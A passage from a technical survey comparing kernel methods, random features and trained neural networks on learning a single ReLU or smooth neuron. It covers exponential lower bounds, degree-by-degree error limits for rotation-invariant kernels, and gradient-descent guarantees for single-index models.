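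The proof of Theorem 4.1 extends the result to every direction with the symmetry argument used for the parities, replacing shuffles with rotations. This works because rotations leave the distributions of the Gaussian inputs and the random rows of W unchanged. The argument does not work for Theorem 4.2, which assumes nothing about the features.

### The same neuron with weights of length 1

Because a ReLU neuron scales with its weights, we can divide both the target and the predictor by d³. A squared error of at most 1/50 on the original neuron is then the same as

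E[(Σ_i (u_i/d³) f_i(x) − max(0, ⟨w̄, x⟩ + b̄))²] ≤ 1/(50 d⁶),

where w̄ = w*/d³ has length 1 and b̄ = b*/d³. The features have not changed, and the smaller coefficients alter the lower bound only by a factor of d³, so it is still exponential. Theorem 4.1 is therefore also a theorem about a neuron of length 1, at a squared error of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for d = 10 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. The variance of such a neuron with no bias is 0.34.

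The theorem's exponential lower bound thus comes from requiring extreme relative accuracy. With noisy labels, no method could reach that accuracy in practice. If the noise has variance σ², even a method that knows the target is a single neuron has a squared error of order dσ²/n with n examples. With d = 100 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, reaching a squared error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ would take about 5 × 10¹¹ examples. Most of the allowed range for the bias is also irrelevant, since at d = 100 a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and a bias below −7.2 is within that squared error of the zero function.

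Yehudai and Shamir point out the trade-off between weight length and error. Their argument works for a neuron whose weight vector has length αd and a root-mean-square error below α/(50d²), so setting α = 1/d gives length 1 and an error of 1/(50d³). They accurately describe the result as one about weights polynomial in d, but a reader who has weights of ordinary size in mind could easily overestimate what it shows.

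It might still be that a neuron of length 1 is exponentially hard at ordinary accuracy and that the proof is just too weak to show it. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, ruled this out for inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. They considered all functions with Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the input by a distance s changes the output by at most Ls. The number r of random ReLUs that approximates any such function with root-mean-square error ε satisfies, up to constant factors,

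log r ≈ min( (L²/ε²) · log(dε²/L² + 2), d · log(L²/(ε²d) + 2) ).

A ReLU neuron whose weight vector has length 1 has Lipschitz constant L = 1. For fixed ε, the first term is proportional to log d, so the number of features needed is only polynomial in d. It becomes exponential in d only when the squared error ε² falls to about 1/d, and the matching lower bound in that case is proved for sine waves, not neurons. Hsu and colleagues choose the distribution of the random ReLUs from L, ε and d, independently of the target, so the features are fixed.

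The polynomial can still be enormous because its exponent grows like 1/ε². At a squared error of 0.01, the exponent is some constant times 100. A single neuron is much simpler than the worst Lipschitz function, so finding its actual error at fixed accuracy requires a sharper calculation.

### Removing the limit on the coefficients

The proof needs a limit on the coefficients because it relies on each feature being almost uncorrelated with the wave. A sum of such features with huge coefficients, most of which cancel, could in principle still come close to the wave. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the limit was unnecessary, and Kamath and colleagues proved this a year later by counting dimensions instead of using correlations.

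They draw t = exp(cd/3)/2 random vectors of length d. With probability at least one half, all the inner products between the corresponding waves are at most 1/(2t) in size. Their lower bound on approximate dimension complexity then implies that approximating the waves requires a number of features proportional to t, whatever the coefficients. They use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to carry this bound over to neurons. If the features fit every neuron with squared error ε/(kA), they fit any sum of k neurons whose squared weights add up to at most A with squared error ε. Each wave has k = 6d² + 3 and A = 4k, so the error allowed per neuron is smaller by a factor of (12d² + 6)². They compensate for this factor by allowing longer weight vectors, up to 14d³, and biases up to 98d⁴.

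The number of features must be exponential in d for any fixed squared error below 1/2. A kernel method with n examples has n features, so n must also be exponential in d, even with no ridge penalty. Like Theorem 4.2, which it improves, this result shows that some neuron in the class is hard but doesn't identify which one. The weights are still of order d³, so the same rescaling gives hardness for a neuron of length 1 at a squared error of order 1/d⁶.

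He, Lao and colleagues (2026) still use the older version in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, writing that even one ReLU neuron can require "exponentially many features or exponentially large output coefficients". This is a fair summary of the 2019 theorem, but the alternative of large coefficients has been unnecessary since 2020, and the summary omits the length of the weights.

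### Wu and Long's theorem for any neuron with a kink

Wu and Long had two complaints about the 2019 result: the bias has to be chosen adversarially, and the coefficients have to be bounded. Their own theorem removes both restrictions. It uses inputs uniform on the sphere of radius 1 and the target max(0, ⟨v, x⟩)^α, where v has length 1 and there is no bias. The ReLU is the case α = 1, and α = 0 is the step function, which jumps from 0 to 1. For any m fixed features, the squared error averaged over v is at least

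C · m^(−(2α+1)/(d−1)),

where C depends on d only through a polynomial in 1/d. If the distribution of the features is invariant under rotations, as for random neurons and kernels that depend only on ⟨x, x′⟩, the same bound holds for every v on average over the draw of the features. So any single neuron of this kind can witness the separation. For the ReLU at d = 100, halving the bound takes 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, times as many features.

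This theorem also concerns an accuracy that gets finer as d grows, because C shrinks polynomially with d. Wu and Long give the polynomial explicitly only for the step function, where C is 1/d up to a constant factor. With 2^d features, the lower bound on the error is then still about 1/(2d). At d = 100 that is about 2 per cent of the step function's variance (again up to a constant), a far less extreme requirement than 1/d⁶. For the ReLU they don't state the power of 1/d, and a small error can still be large relative to the neuron, whose mean square on the unit sphere is only 1/(2d). For a single draw of m features, with m up to 2^d, they guarantee the lower bound only with a probability polynomial in 1/d.

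### Smooth activations and the length of the weights

The proof computes the eigenvalues of the random-features kernel. On the sphere, the eigenvalue for polynomials of degree k is the square of

η_k = c_{d,k} ∫ σ^(k)(t) (1 − t²)^(k + (d−3)/2) dt, with t running from −1 to 1,

where σ^(k) is the k-th derivative of the activation and c_{d,k} is an explicit constant. This formula holds for smooth σ. If the derivatives grow no faster than k!, the eigenvalues fall so quickly that the sum of all those after the m-th is at most a constant times 1/m. The sigmoid, softplus, arctangent, GELU and Swish activations all satisfy this condition. The ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero, and its eigenvalues decay much more slowly.

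For smooth activations, the separation depends on r, the largest allowed value of ‖w‖ + |b|. Wu and Long bound the worst squared error over all two-layer networks whose output weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1. Their inputs have length 1, while Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so one has to divide the weights by √d to compare the results.

| Largest weight length r (inputs of length 1) | Same weight for inputs of length √d | Worst squared error with the best m fixed features |
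|---|---|---|
| r = 1, smooth activations listed above | 1/√d | at most of order d/m |
| any r, arctangent | r/√d | at most of order d⁴r² / m^min(1/2, 1/r²) |
| r = d^α with α > 1/2, arctangent | d^(α−1/2) | at least of order 1/d³, for m up to about 2^(C·d^(2α−1)) |

At r = 1, a network with m neurons has a squared error of order 1/m, so the best fixed features, which are polynomials, do worse by at most a factor of about d. The separation is negligible in this sense. As r grows, the upper bound weakens quickly: halving it takes 16 times as many features at r = 2 and 2¹⁰⁰ times as many at r = 10, though neither number depends on d. The number of features needed becomes exponential again once r is a large enough power of d, because a sigmoid with very long weights is almost a step function. This has been proved for a broad class of smooth activations that resemble the sigmoid or the ReLU,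 and for the arctangent any power above 1/2 is enough.

The negligible case is less surprising when the weights are rescaled for Gaussian inputs. At d = 100, r = 1 corresponds to a weight vector of length 0.1, so ⟨w, x⟩ has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and a smooth activation is nearly a straight line over that range. The threshold r = √d corresponds to a weight vector of length 1, where neither bound is informative. The upper bound for the arctangent decays like m^(−1/d), and the lower bound applies only when r grows like a power of d greater than 1/2. These results therefore leave open how hard it is for fixed features to approximate a smooth neuron with unit-length weights on Gaussian inputs.

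## Exact error of rotation-invariant kernels on a single neuron

If a neuron's weight vector has length 1 and the required accuracy stays fixed as d grows, the error of the standard kernels has an exact limit. Ghorbani and colleagues computed it for inputs uniform on the sphere of radius √d and for rotation-invariant kernels, whose value doesn't change when both inputs are rotated together. On the sphere, every such kernel has the form k(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) for some function h of one variable. These include the Gaussian kernel and the network kernels K_RF and K_NT.

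### The error, degree by degree

Let T_ℓ be the part of E[f*(x)²] that comes from degrees above ℓ. This is the squared error of the best polynomial of degree at most ℓ, and T_0 is the variance of f*. Suppose n grows faster than d^ℓ log d but no faster than d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some δ > 0. As d grows, the test error of kernel ridge regression then differs from T_ℓ by at most a vanishing fraction of the sum of E[f*(x)²] and the noise variance. The kernel therefore learns the components of f* up to degree ℓ and none above it. With d^1.5 examples it finds the best linear function, and with d^2.5 the best quadratic. Increasing n from d^2.1 to d^2.9 does not reduce the error in the limit.

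No other rule for choosing the weights does better in the limit. Ghorbani and colleagues also show that even the best combination Σ a_i h(⟨x_i, x⟩/d), chosen with full knowledge of f*, has limiting error at least T_ℓ. Every ridge penalty λ between 0 and some positive constant gives the same limiting error, although the predictor passes almost exactly through the noisy training labels when λ is close to 0.

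The same staircase limits networks that stay near their initialization, with the number of neurons N in place of n. With unlimited data, only the features restrict the fit. When N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), random features leave an error of T_ℓ. The NTK features x_j σ′(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩) leave T_(ℓ+1), which is one degree better because N neurons supply Nd coefficients instead of N. The two methods have the same limit when they have the same number of coefficients. Both results require an activation with nonzero Hermite coefficients at the relevant degrees.

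That paper conjectured that when n and N are both finite, the smaller of the two sets the error. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved this for random features in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. With d^2.5 examples, d³ random features are as good as infinitely many, while d^1.5 features give only a linear fit.

### Why the steps fall at powers of d

A rotation-invariant kernel has the same eigenvalue, about h^(k)(0)/d^k, for all polynomials of degree k, where h^(k)(0) is the k-th derivative of h at 0. So each degree has a fixed share of the kernel's total weight, h^(k)(0)/k!, spread evenly over about d^k/k! independent polynomials.

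Kernel ridge regression shrinks each component of the target by a factor ξ/(ξ + ν), where ξ is the component's eigenvalue and ν is an effective penalty. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, give the equation that determines ν:

n = λ/ν + Σ_j ξ_j/(ξ_j + ν).

Components with eigenvalues far below ν contribute about ξ_j/ν each, as if their eigenvalues were part of λ. So ν is roughly (λ + κ)/n, where κ is the kernel's total weight above degree ℓ. Shrinkage has little effect on a component of degree k when d^(−k) is much larger than 1/n, that is, when n is much larger than d^k. Fitting the noise does little harm because the effective penalty stays positive even at λ = 0.

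If h^(k)(0) = 0, the kernel never fits degree k, no matter how many examples it has, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out. This affects a very common case. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, writing t for the cosine of the angle between the inputs,

K_NT = t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + …,

with no t³ and no higher odd powers. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid the problem by using the shifted ReLU max(0, z − 0.5) in their simulations. (A remark in their paper lists the even degrees as the missing ones, but that is the pattern for the ReLU's derivative.) A third layer also brings the odd powers back, because composing such a series with itself produces every power of t.

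### The proof for one fixed target

The projection lemma bounds the average over many targets. Here the target is fixed and the features are random, so nearly the same bound applies to each target separately.

Take N random features g_i(x) = σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) and a target f* with no component of degree ℓ or lower. Let V_i = E[f* g_i], and let U be the N × N matrix of inner products E[g_i g_j]. The best linear combination of the features captures VᵀU⁻¹V of the target's squared norm. This is at most ‖V‖² divided by the smallest eigenvalue of U, so the proof has to show that V is small and U is far from singular.

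For V, let s_k be the squared norm of a feature's degree-k part, which is the same for every feature, and let B_k be the number of independent polynomials of degree k. A random direction w_i has no reason to line up with f*, and the average of V_i² over w_i is the sum over k > ℓ of s_k/B_k times the squared norm of the target's degree-k part. For U, the degree-k parts of two different features have a normalised inner product of typical size 1/√B_k. When N is well below d^(ℓ+1), these are so small that the high-degree part of U is close to S times the identity, where S is the sum of s_k over k > ℓ. Most of the work in the paper goes into this step, since N² small entries could still add up. The smallest eigenvalue of U is then at least about S, and the captured fraction is at most about

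N · max_k (s_k/B_k) / S ≤ N/B_(ℓ+1).

This goes to zero as long as N ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ).

The kernel bound follows from the random features bound by a change of notation. In the kernel predictor Σ a_i h(⟨x_i, x⟩/d), let w_i = x_i/√d and σ_d(u) = h(u/√d). Then h(⟨x_i, x⟩/d) = σ_d(⟨w_i, x⟩), and the w_i are uniform on the unit sphere because the training inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d. The kernel predictor is therefore a random features network with n neurons, weights w_i and activation σ_d. The random features bound requires only that the activation have a finite mean square, and the activation may depend on d, so the bound applies with n in place of N.

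### Networks of any depth

The theorem covers the NTK of a fully connected network with any number of layers, provided the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and a variance that depends only on the layer. If both inputs are rotated by a matrix S, the first layer computes W_1 S x instead of W_1 x. W_1 S has the same distribution as W_1, and later layers depend on the input only through the first layer's output, so the joint distribution of the activations and backpropagated derivatives doesn't change. The first layer's weights contribute a term to the kernel with a factor ⟨x, x′⟩, which rotation also preserves, so the kernel is unchanged.

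Depth changes only the function h, and h does not appear in T_ℓ. A lazily trained network with fifty layers therefore has the same limiting error as one with two, if neither kernel has a zero coefficient at a degree that matters. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, because their filters act on patches of neighbouring pixels and a general rotation mixes pixels from across the whole image.

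### A ReLU neuron with weights of length 1

For max(0, ⟨w*, x⟩) with ‖w*‖ = 1, the Hermite coefficients give T_ℓ. Integration by parts gives μ_k = E[σ^(k)(z)], and the second derivative of the ReLU is a Dirac delta at 0. So μ_k = He_(k−2)(0)/√(2π) for k ≥ 2, which is zero for odd k ≥ 3. For even k, the contribution μ_k²/k! equals ((k − 3)!!)²/(2π k!), where (k − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to k − 3 (and 1 for k = 2).

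| Degree ℓ | Share of variance at degree ℓ | Share left after degree ℓ | Independent polynomials of degree ℓ, d = 100 | d^ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 100 | 10² |
| 2 | 23.3% | 3.3% | 5,049 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 0 | 3.3% | 171,600 | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4,416,225 | 10⁸ |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6 billion | 10¹² |
| 8 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 324 billion | 10¹⁶ |

These are the shares for Gaussian inputs. On the sphere at d = 100 the shares left differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

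Read literally, the theorem puts the kernel's error at 27 per cent of the variance between 10² and 10⁴ examples and at 3.3 per cent all the way from 10⁴ to 10⁸. But the theorem is a limit, and it does not distinguish d⁴ from d⁴/24. At d = 100 that is the difference between 100 million and about 4 million. A finite-d estimate comes from the equation for ν together with the companion formula for the error on noiseless labels,

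error = Σ_j θ_j² (ν/(ξ_j + ν))² / (1 − (1/n) Σ_j (ξ_j/(ξ_j + ν))²),

where θ_j is the target's coefficient on the j-th eigenfunction. The next table applies it to the kernel exp(⟨x, x′⟩/d) with λ close to 0. The column before that one gives the lowest error that any n fixed features can reach on average over the direction of w*, from Wu and Long's eigenvalue formula. For a rotation-invariant kernel this floor applies to every direction.

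| Examples at d = 100 | Limit theorem | Floor for any n fixed features | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (d^1.5) | 27% | 22% | 26% |
| 10,000 (d²) | boundary | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 100,000 (d^2.5) | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 10,000,000 (d^3.5) | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

At 100,000 examples, the exponential kernel does worse than the limit because it partly fits the 171,600 cubics, which a ReLU neuron doesn't contain. At 10 million, it does better than the limit because there are only 4.4 million quartics. The overall pattern still holds, with 100 times as much data roughly halving the error. For suitably smooth neurons, gradient descent needs only about d log d examples.

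How the cost grows with accuracy depends on the tail of the series. By Stirling's formula, the contribution at an even degree k is about 0.127 k^(−5/2), and summing over the even degrees above ℓ gives

T_ℓ ≈ 0.042 ℓ^(−3/2).

To reach a squared error of ε, the kernel must therefore learn up to degree ℓ ≈ 0.12 ε^(−2/3), which takes about d^(0.12 ε^(−2/3)) examples. An error of 0.001, or 0.3 per cent of the variance, requires degree 12, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ independent polynomials of that degree in 100 variables. Halving ε multiplies the exponent by 1.6. The exponent grows more slowly than in the worst case among functions as steep as the neuron, where the number of random ReLUs needed has an exponent of order 1/ε.

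Kernels learn smooth neurons more easily. For the sigmoid-shaped activation erf(z), only odd degrees k contribute to the variance, and their contributions shrink slightly faster than (2/3)^k. A linear fit leaves 8.6 per cent of the variance unexplained, a cubic 1.9 per cent and a fifth-degree polynomial 0.5 per cent. The exponent of d in the number of examples needed to reach error ε therefore grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). A kernel still needs on the order of d³ examples to reduce the error from 8.6 to 1.9 per cent.

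At a fixed ε the cost is thus a polynomial in d, whereas Yehudai and Shamir's exponential lower bound concerns a squared error of order 1/d⁶ on a neuron of length 1. There ε falls as d grows, so the exponent grows along with d. A rough extrapolation suggests where the exponential cost begins. Putting ε = d^(−3/2) into the formula for ℓ gives a degree of 0.12d, and the number of polynomials whose degree is a fixed fraction of d is exponential in d. (The theorem assumes a fixed ℓ, so this is only a heuristic.)

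### A cubic in one coordinate

The function x_1³ − 3x_1 also depends on a single direction, but unlike the ReLU neuron, it has all but a fraction of order 1/d² of its variance at degree 3. Ghorbani and colleagues use it as an example of a target on which a lazily trained network of any depth cannot beat a constant prediction until n reaches about d³. At d = 100, a rotation-invariant kernel with 10,000 examples explains on average at most 10,000/171,600, or 5.8 per cent, of the variance. With the same number of examples, the exponential kernel explains about 93 per cent of the ReLU neuron's variance.

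So the kernel's error depends on the degrees at which g(⟨w*, x⟩) has its variance. Having a target that depends on only one direction does not reduce the error.

### Rotation invariance as the cause

The theorem rests on two symmetries: the inputs have no preferred direction, and neither does the kernel. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, asked whether the barrier was an accident of the sphere. They let the inputs be Σ^(1/2)W, where W has independent entries and Σ is any covariance matrix, and measured dimension by

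d_eff = tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖,

the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. For bounded targets, they proved that Gaussian kernels, inner-product kernels and the NTK of any depth can consistently learn at most polynomials of some fixed degree when n is a fixed power of d_eff. Rescaling the kernel does not remove the barrier.

Their degree bound is loose, as they acknowledge. At n = d_eff^2.5 it rules out degrees above 10, or above 5 if the inputs are projected onto a sphere, whereas the exact limit for uniform inputs on the sphere is degree 2. The paper's contribution is covering so many kernels and input distributions.

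Others had proved that kernels succeed in high dimensions, but they assumed that the target's norm in the kernel's space H stays bounded as d grows. Donhauser and colleagues show that this norm diverges even for f*(x) = x_1. The eigenvalues also imply this growth, since a polynomial of degree k with mean square 1 has a squared norm of order d^k in H.

Mei and colleagues extended the exact formula to inputs uniform on {+1, −1}^d. On these inputs, the polynomials of degree k are combinations of k-entry parities, so a kernel of the form h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) learns nothing about a 4-entry parity until n is about d⁴. They also proved that, for general kernels, kernel ridge regression recovers the target's projection onto the top eigenfunctions and shrinks its other components to zero, provided that the eigenfunctions do not concentrate on a few unusual inputs and that k(x, x) is nearly the same for most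 x.

*A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (2024) cites the barrier as a reason to study kernels that are not rotation-invariant. Such a kernel could give He_3(⟨w*, x⟩) a large eigenvalue for one particular w*. As with the parities, this helps only if the designer already has some information about the target.

### Inputs that vary along the target's directions

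Sometimes the inputs themselves carry this information. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, split the input into a signal part and a noise part. The signal part has d₀ = d^η coordinates with 0 < η < 1, each with variance r² = d^κ, and the other coordinates have variance 1. The target depends only on the signal part, but the kernel is still rotation-invariant, and nobody tells it which directions are which. The error again tends to T_ℓ, except that the windows now run from d_eff^ℓ to d_eff^(ℓ+1), with

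d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²) = d^max(η, 1−κ).

For this model, the definition agrees with Donhauser and colleagues' up to a constant factor. A signal coordinate contributes r² times as much to ⟨x, x′⟩/d as a noise coordinate, so the eigenvalue of a degree-k polynomial in the signal coordinates rises from about d^(−k) to about (r²/d)^k. The dimension can't fall below d₀, because the kernel must still distinguish about d₀^k/k! polynomials in the signal coordinates.

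Here are the costs for d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the sizes that Ghorbani and colleagues used in their simulations:

| Variance r² of a signal coordinate | d_eff | Order of n for degree 2 | Order of n for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 270 million |
| 64 or more | 16 | 256 | 66,000 |

When κ is near 0, the inputs are almost isotropic and the original theorem applies. As κ rises towards 1 − η, the kernel improves steadily. Beyond that point (r² = 64 in the table), it does as well as it would without the noise coordinates.

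The bound on the best error that N neurons can achieve depends on d₀ but not on κ. The gap between networks and NTK features therefore narrows as κ grows and disappears from the bounds at κ = 1 − η. For a single-neuron target, the gap narrows but does not close, because one neuron represents the target exactly while the kernel still needs on the order of d₀⁴ examples to learn the degree-4 part.

Real inputs rarely split into two distinct groups of coordinates. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose j-th direction has variance proportional to j^(−α), which resembles the spectra of natural images. The effective dimension is then of order d^(1−α) for α < 1 and stays bounded for α > 1. Rizzi and colleagues turned Wortsman and Loureiro's upper bounds on the error into exact formulas. They showed that for α < 1, the kernel learns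 the degree-m part from about d^(m(1−α)) examples only if the target concentrates on the high-variance directions. Otherwise it needs the usual d^m, despite the smaller effective dimension.

For single-index targets, the number of examples the kernel needs depends on the direction of w*. With d = 100 and α = 1/2, d_eff is about 18.6. If w* lies along the direction of largest variance, the kernel needs on the order of 350 examples to learn degree 2 and 120,000 to learn degree 4, compared with 10⁴ and 10⁸ for isotropic inputs. If w* is random or lies along the direction of smallest variance, the thresholds remain powers of d. The kernel also learns a neuron with a random direction at a steady rate only when α > 1, where the data are effectively finite-dimensional. These single-index results assume that Hermite polynomials can replace the kernel's true eigenfunctions when computing the error,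 a conjecture that Rizzi and colleagues support numerically.

Training a network can produce the same alignment from isotropic inputs. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-layer network after one large gradient step on a single-index target whose link function has a nonzero degree-1 part. The kernel of the updated features is approximately the original rotation-invariant kernel applied to Γ^(1/2)x, where Γ = A·I + B·w*w*ᵀ with A, B > 0. This stretches the inputs along w* by an amount that grows with the step size.

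## Guarantees that gradient descent learns a single direction

The lower bounds on kernels still need a matching guarantee that gradient descent on a network learns the same functions. The smallest network with such a proven guarantee is a single neuron trained on labels that another neuron produced.

### One neuron fitted to one neuron

Let the labels be y = σ(⟨w*, x⟩), perhaps with noise of mean zero, and let gradient descent minimise

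F(w) = ½ E[(σ(⟨w, x⟩) − σ(⟨w*, x⟩))²].

F is usually not convex, but for an increasing σ its gradient never points the wrong way. Differentiating gives

⟨∇F(w), w − w*⟩ = E[(σ(⟨w, x⟩) − σ(⟨w*, x⟩)) · σ′(⟨w, x⟩) · (⟨w, x⟩ − ⟨w*, x⟩)].

The first and third factors have the same sign because σ is increasing, and the second factor is positive. If the inputs vary in every direction, the expectation is therefore positive unless w = w*. So a small step against the gradient brings w closer to w*, and w* is the only stationary point of F.

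This argument assumes unlimited data, but Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) extended it to finite samples in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*. Once n exceeds a constant times d log d, the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss are close to their expected values at every w in a ball around the origin, so the training loss also has a single local minimum there. Gradient descent converges to this minimum at a geometric rate independent of d and n, and the minimum lies within order √(d log n / n) of w*. They proved this for labels of 0 or 1, where σ(⟨w*, x⟩) is the probability of a 1. The inputs need not be Gaussian, but σ must have a positive slope everywhere and three bounded derivatives.

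The sigmoid meets these conditions, but the ReLU does not, because its slope is zero for negative inputs and the product above vanishes on part of the input space. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) showed that the inner product is still at least a constant times ‖w − w*‖² if σ never decreases and has a slope bounded away from zero just above 0, the input density near the origin is bounded below in every plane, and w is not too long and does not point almost exactly away from w*. For the ReLU, training might still get stuck only at the origin. A small random start lands closer to w* than the origin is with probability near one half, and gradient descent converges from there. If the inputs are also spherically symmetric, the probability of success is close to 1, because the angle between w and w* never grows during training. This last result is proved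 for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. The analysis uses the expected loss or a fresh example at every step, so it doesn't give a sample count of order d log d.

The condition on the inputs is necessary. Yehudai and Shamir construct a distribution on d points, one on each coordinate axis, with signs chosen to work badly with the random initialisation. The i-th weight affects the output only on the i-th point. If the neuron is off there at the start, the gradient for that weight is zero and the weight never moves. With probability exponentially close to 1, this freezes at least a quarter of the weights, and the loss stays above a quarter of the loss from predicting zero. On these points the target equals the linear function ⟨w*, x⟩, so linear regression learns it.

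The model in these theorems has the same form as the target, so the learner already knows σ and only has to find one direction. The kernels in the lower bounds, by contrast, have to work for any target. A fair comparison needs a wide network whose design assumes neither σ nor that the target depends on a single direction.

### One gradient step on a wide network

Take the two-layer network f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) on Gaussian inputs. The random w_i have length about 1 and the random a_i have size about 1/√N, so the output starts near zero. Let y = g(⟨w*, x⟩), where w* has length 1 and g has mean zero. One gradient step on the first layer, with the a_i held fixed, changes neuron i to

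w_i + η a_i · (1/n) Σ_j y_j σ′(⟨w_i, x_j⟩) x_j,

apart from a small term that comes from the initial output. When n is large, the average over examples is close to its expectation, and integration by parts splits the expectation into two directions:

E[g(⟨w*, x⟩) σ′(⟨w, x⟩) x] = E[g′(⟨w*, x⟩) σ′(⟨w, x⟩)] w* + E[g(⟨w*, x⟩) σ″(⟨w, x⟩)] w.

Let m = ⟨w, w*⟩, which is about 1/√d for a random w. Writing μ_k(g) and μ_k(σ) for the Hermite coefficients of the two functions, the coefficient of w* is

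μ_1(g)μ_1(σ) + μ_2(g)μ_2(σ) m + μ_3(g)μ_3(σ) m²/2 + ….

The coefficient of w is at most of order m, because g has mean zero. If g has a linear part (μ_1(g) ≠ 0), the step therefore pushes every neuron towards or away from w*, depending on the sign of a_i, and this push does not weaken as d grows.

To leading order the push is the same for all neurons apart from the factor a_i, and its direction is

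β̂ = (1/n) Σ_j y_j x_j.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that the whole first gradient differs from this single-direction matrix by a fraction of order log²n/√n. The average of β̂ is μ_1(g)w*, and its sampling noise has squared length of about (d/n)E[y²]. The cosine ρ of the angle between β̂ and w* therefore satisfies

ρ² ≈ μ_1(g)² / (μ_1(g)² + (d/n) E[y²]).

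A number of examples proportional to d is enough for gradient descent to find a direction whose cosine with the true direction stays away from zero as d grows, while a random direction has a cosine of about 1/√d.

Whether this alignment helps depends on the step size η. Ba and colleagues let n, d and N grow in proportion, and refit the output weights by ridge regression on a fresh set of examples. With η of order 1, each neuron moves only by about 1/√N. σ is nearly linear over that distance, so the step adds essentially only a linear function of ⟨β̂, x⟩ to the features. For odd σ, they proved that any fixed number of these steps leaves the error at or above that of the best linear function of x, although a single step improves on the initial random features. With η of order √N, the neurons move about as far as their initial length, which is far enough for the curvature of σ to matter. For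 certain link functions g, the error then falls below that of the best linear function with n proportional to d. Rotation-invariant kernels need order d² examples to do this.

After the larger step, the input to neuron i is ⟨w_i⁰, x⟩ + c_i t, where t = ⟨β̂, x⟩ and c_i varies across neurons. Averaging over the random initial weights of many neurons with similar c_i gives a smoothed copy of σ evaluated at c_i t, which depends only on t. The second layer combines these curves to fit a function of one variable, so the number of examples it needs depends on the required accuracy but not on d. In the kernel of Lobo and colleagues, the same effect appears as extra variance along w* of order η²/d, which grows from a constant to nearly d as η goes from √d to nearly d.

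The table shows how much the one step helps for a ReLU neuron with d = 100 and noiseless, mean-subtracted labels. If β̂ has cosine ρ with w*, the best function of ⟨β̂, x⟩ leaves a fraction Σ_k s_k(1 − ρ^(2k)) of the variance unexplained, where s_k is the fraction of the neuron's variance at degree k. The last two columns repeat the errors computed for kernels.

| Examples at d = 100 | Cosine of β̂ with w* | Left by the best function of ⟨β̂, x⟩ | Floor for any n fixed features | Exponential kernel |
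|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.993 | 1.9% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.9993 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The one-step direction gets below the floor at every sample size in the table, which is possible because β̂ depends on the labels. The third column assumes an ideal second layer, so it leaves out the examples needed to fit one, but the number of those examples does not grow with d.

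### Links without a linear part

If μ_1(g) = 0, the first term in the push is zero. For g(z) = z² − 1, the leading term is μ_2(g)μ_2(σ)m, which is of order 1/√d. The sampling noise has length √(d/n), so the push exceeds the noise only when n is well above d². This agrees with the 2022 theorem of Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, which uses d² examples and also takes one step on the first layer before fitting the second.

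The information exponent of g is the lowest positive degree s with μ_s(g) ≠ 0. The ReLU and the sigmoid have s = 1, |z| and z² have s = 2, and the Hermite polynomial He_s has information exponent s. Small changes in a formula can change the exponent. For example, z³ has s = 1 because z³ = He_3 + 3z, but z³ − 3z has s = 3. In general, the push from a random start has size d^(−(s−1)/2), so one giant step needs on the order of d^s examples to find the direction.

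Bietti, Bruna and colleagues, in *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained the same exponent when the link is unknown and the network is trained to convergence. All neurons in their ReLU network share one inner weight vector θ of length 1, and each has its own sign and bias, fixed at random initial values. For a fixed θ, training the output weights is a random features regression in the single variable ⟨θ, x⟩. They proved that, with a number of neurons that does not depend on d, the expected loss has critical points only where θ = ±w* or where θ is orthogonal to w*.

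A random θ starts close to the second kind of critical point, because almost every direction in high dimensions is nearly orthogonal to w*. The procedure first trains θ alone, then trains θ and the output weights together, and finally refits the output weights on fresh data. For s ≥ 3, it finds the direction with about d^s examples, with probability close to one half. For s = 1 and s = 2, the guarantee requires more examples, about d² and d^2.5, because the ReLU is not smooth. With a smooth activation, d^s is enough. The error after the final refit has two parts: the error from the direction, which scales as d/n, and the error from the link, which doesn't depend on d. The procedure assumes that the target depends on only one direction, but it doesn't assume a particular function of that direction.

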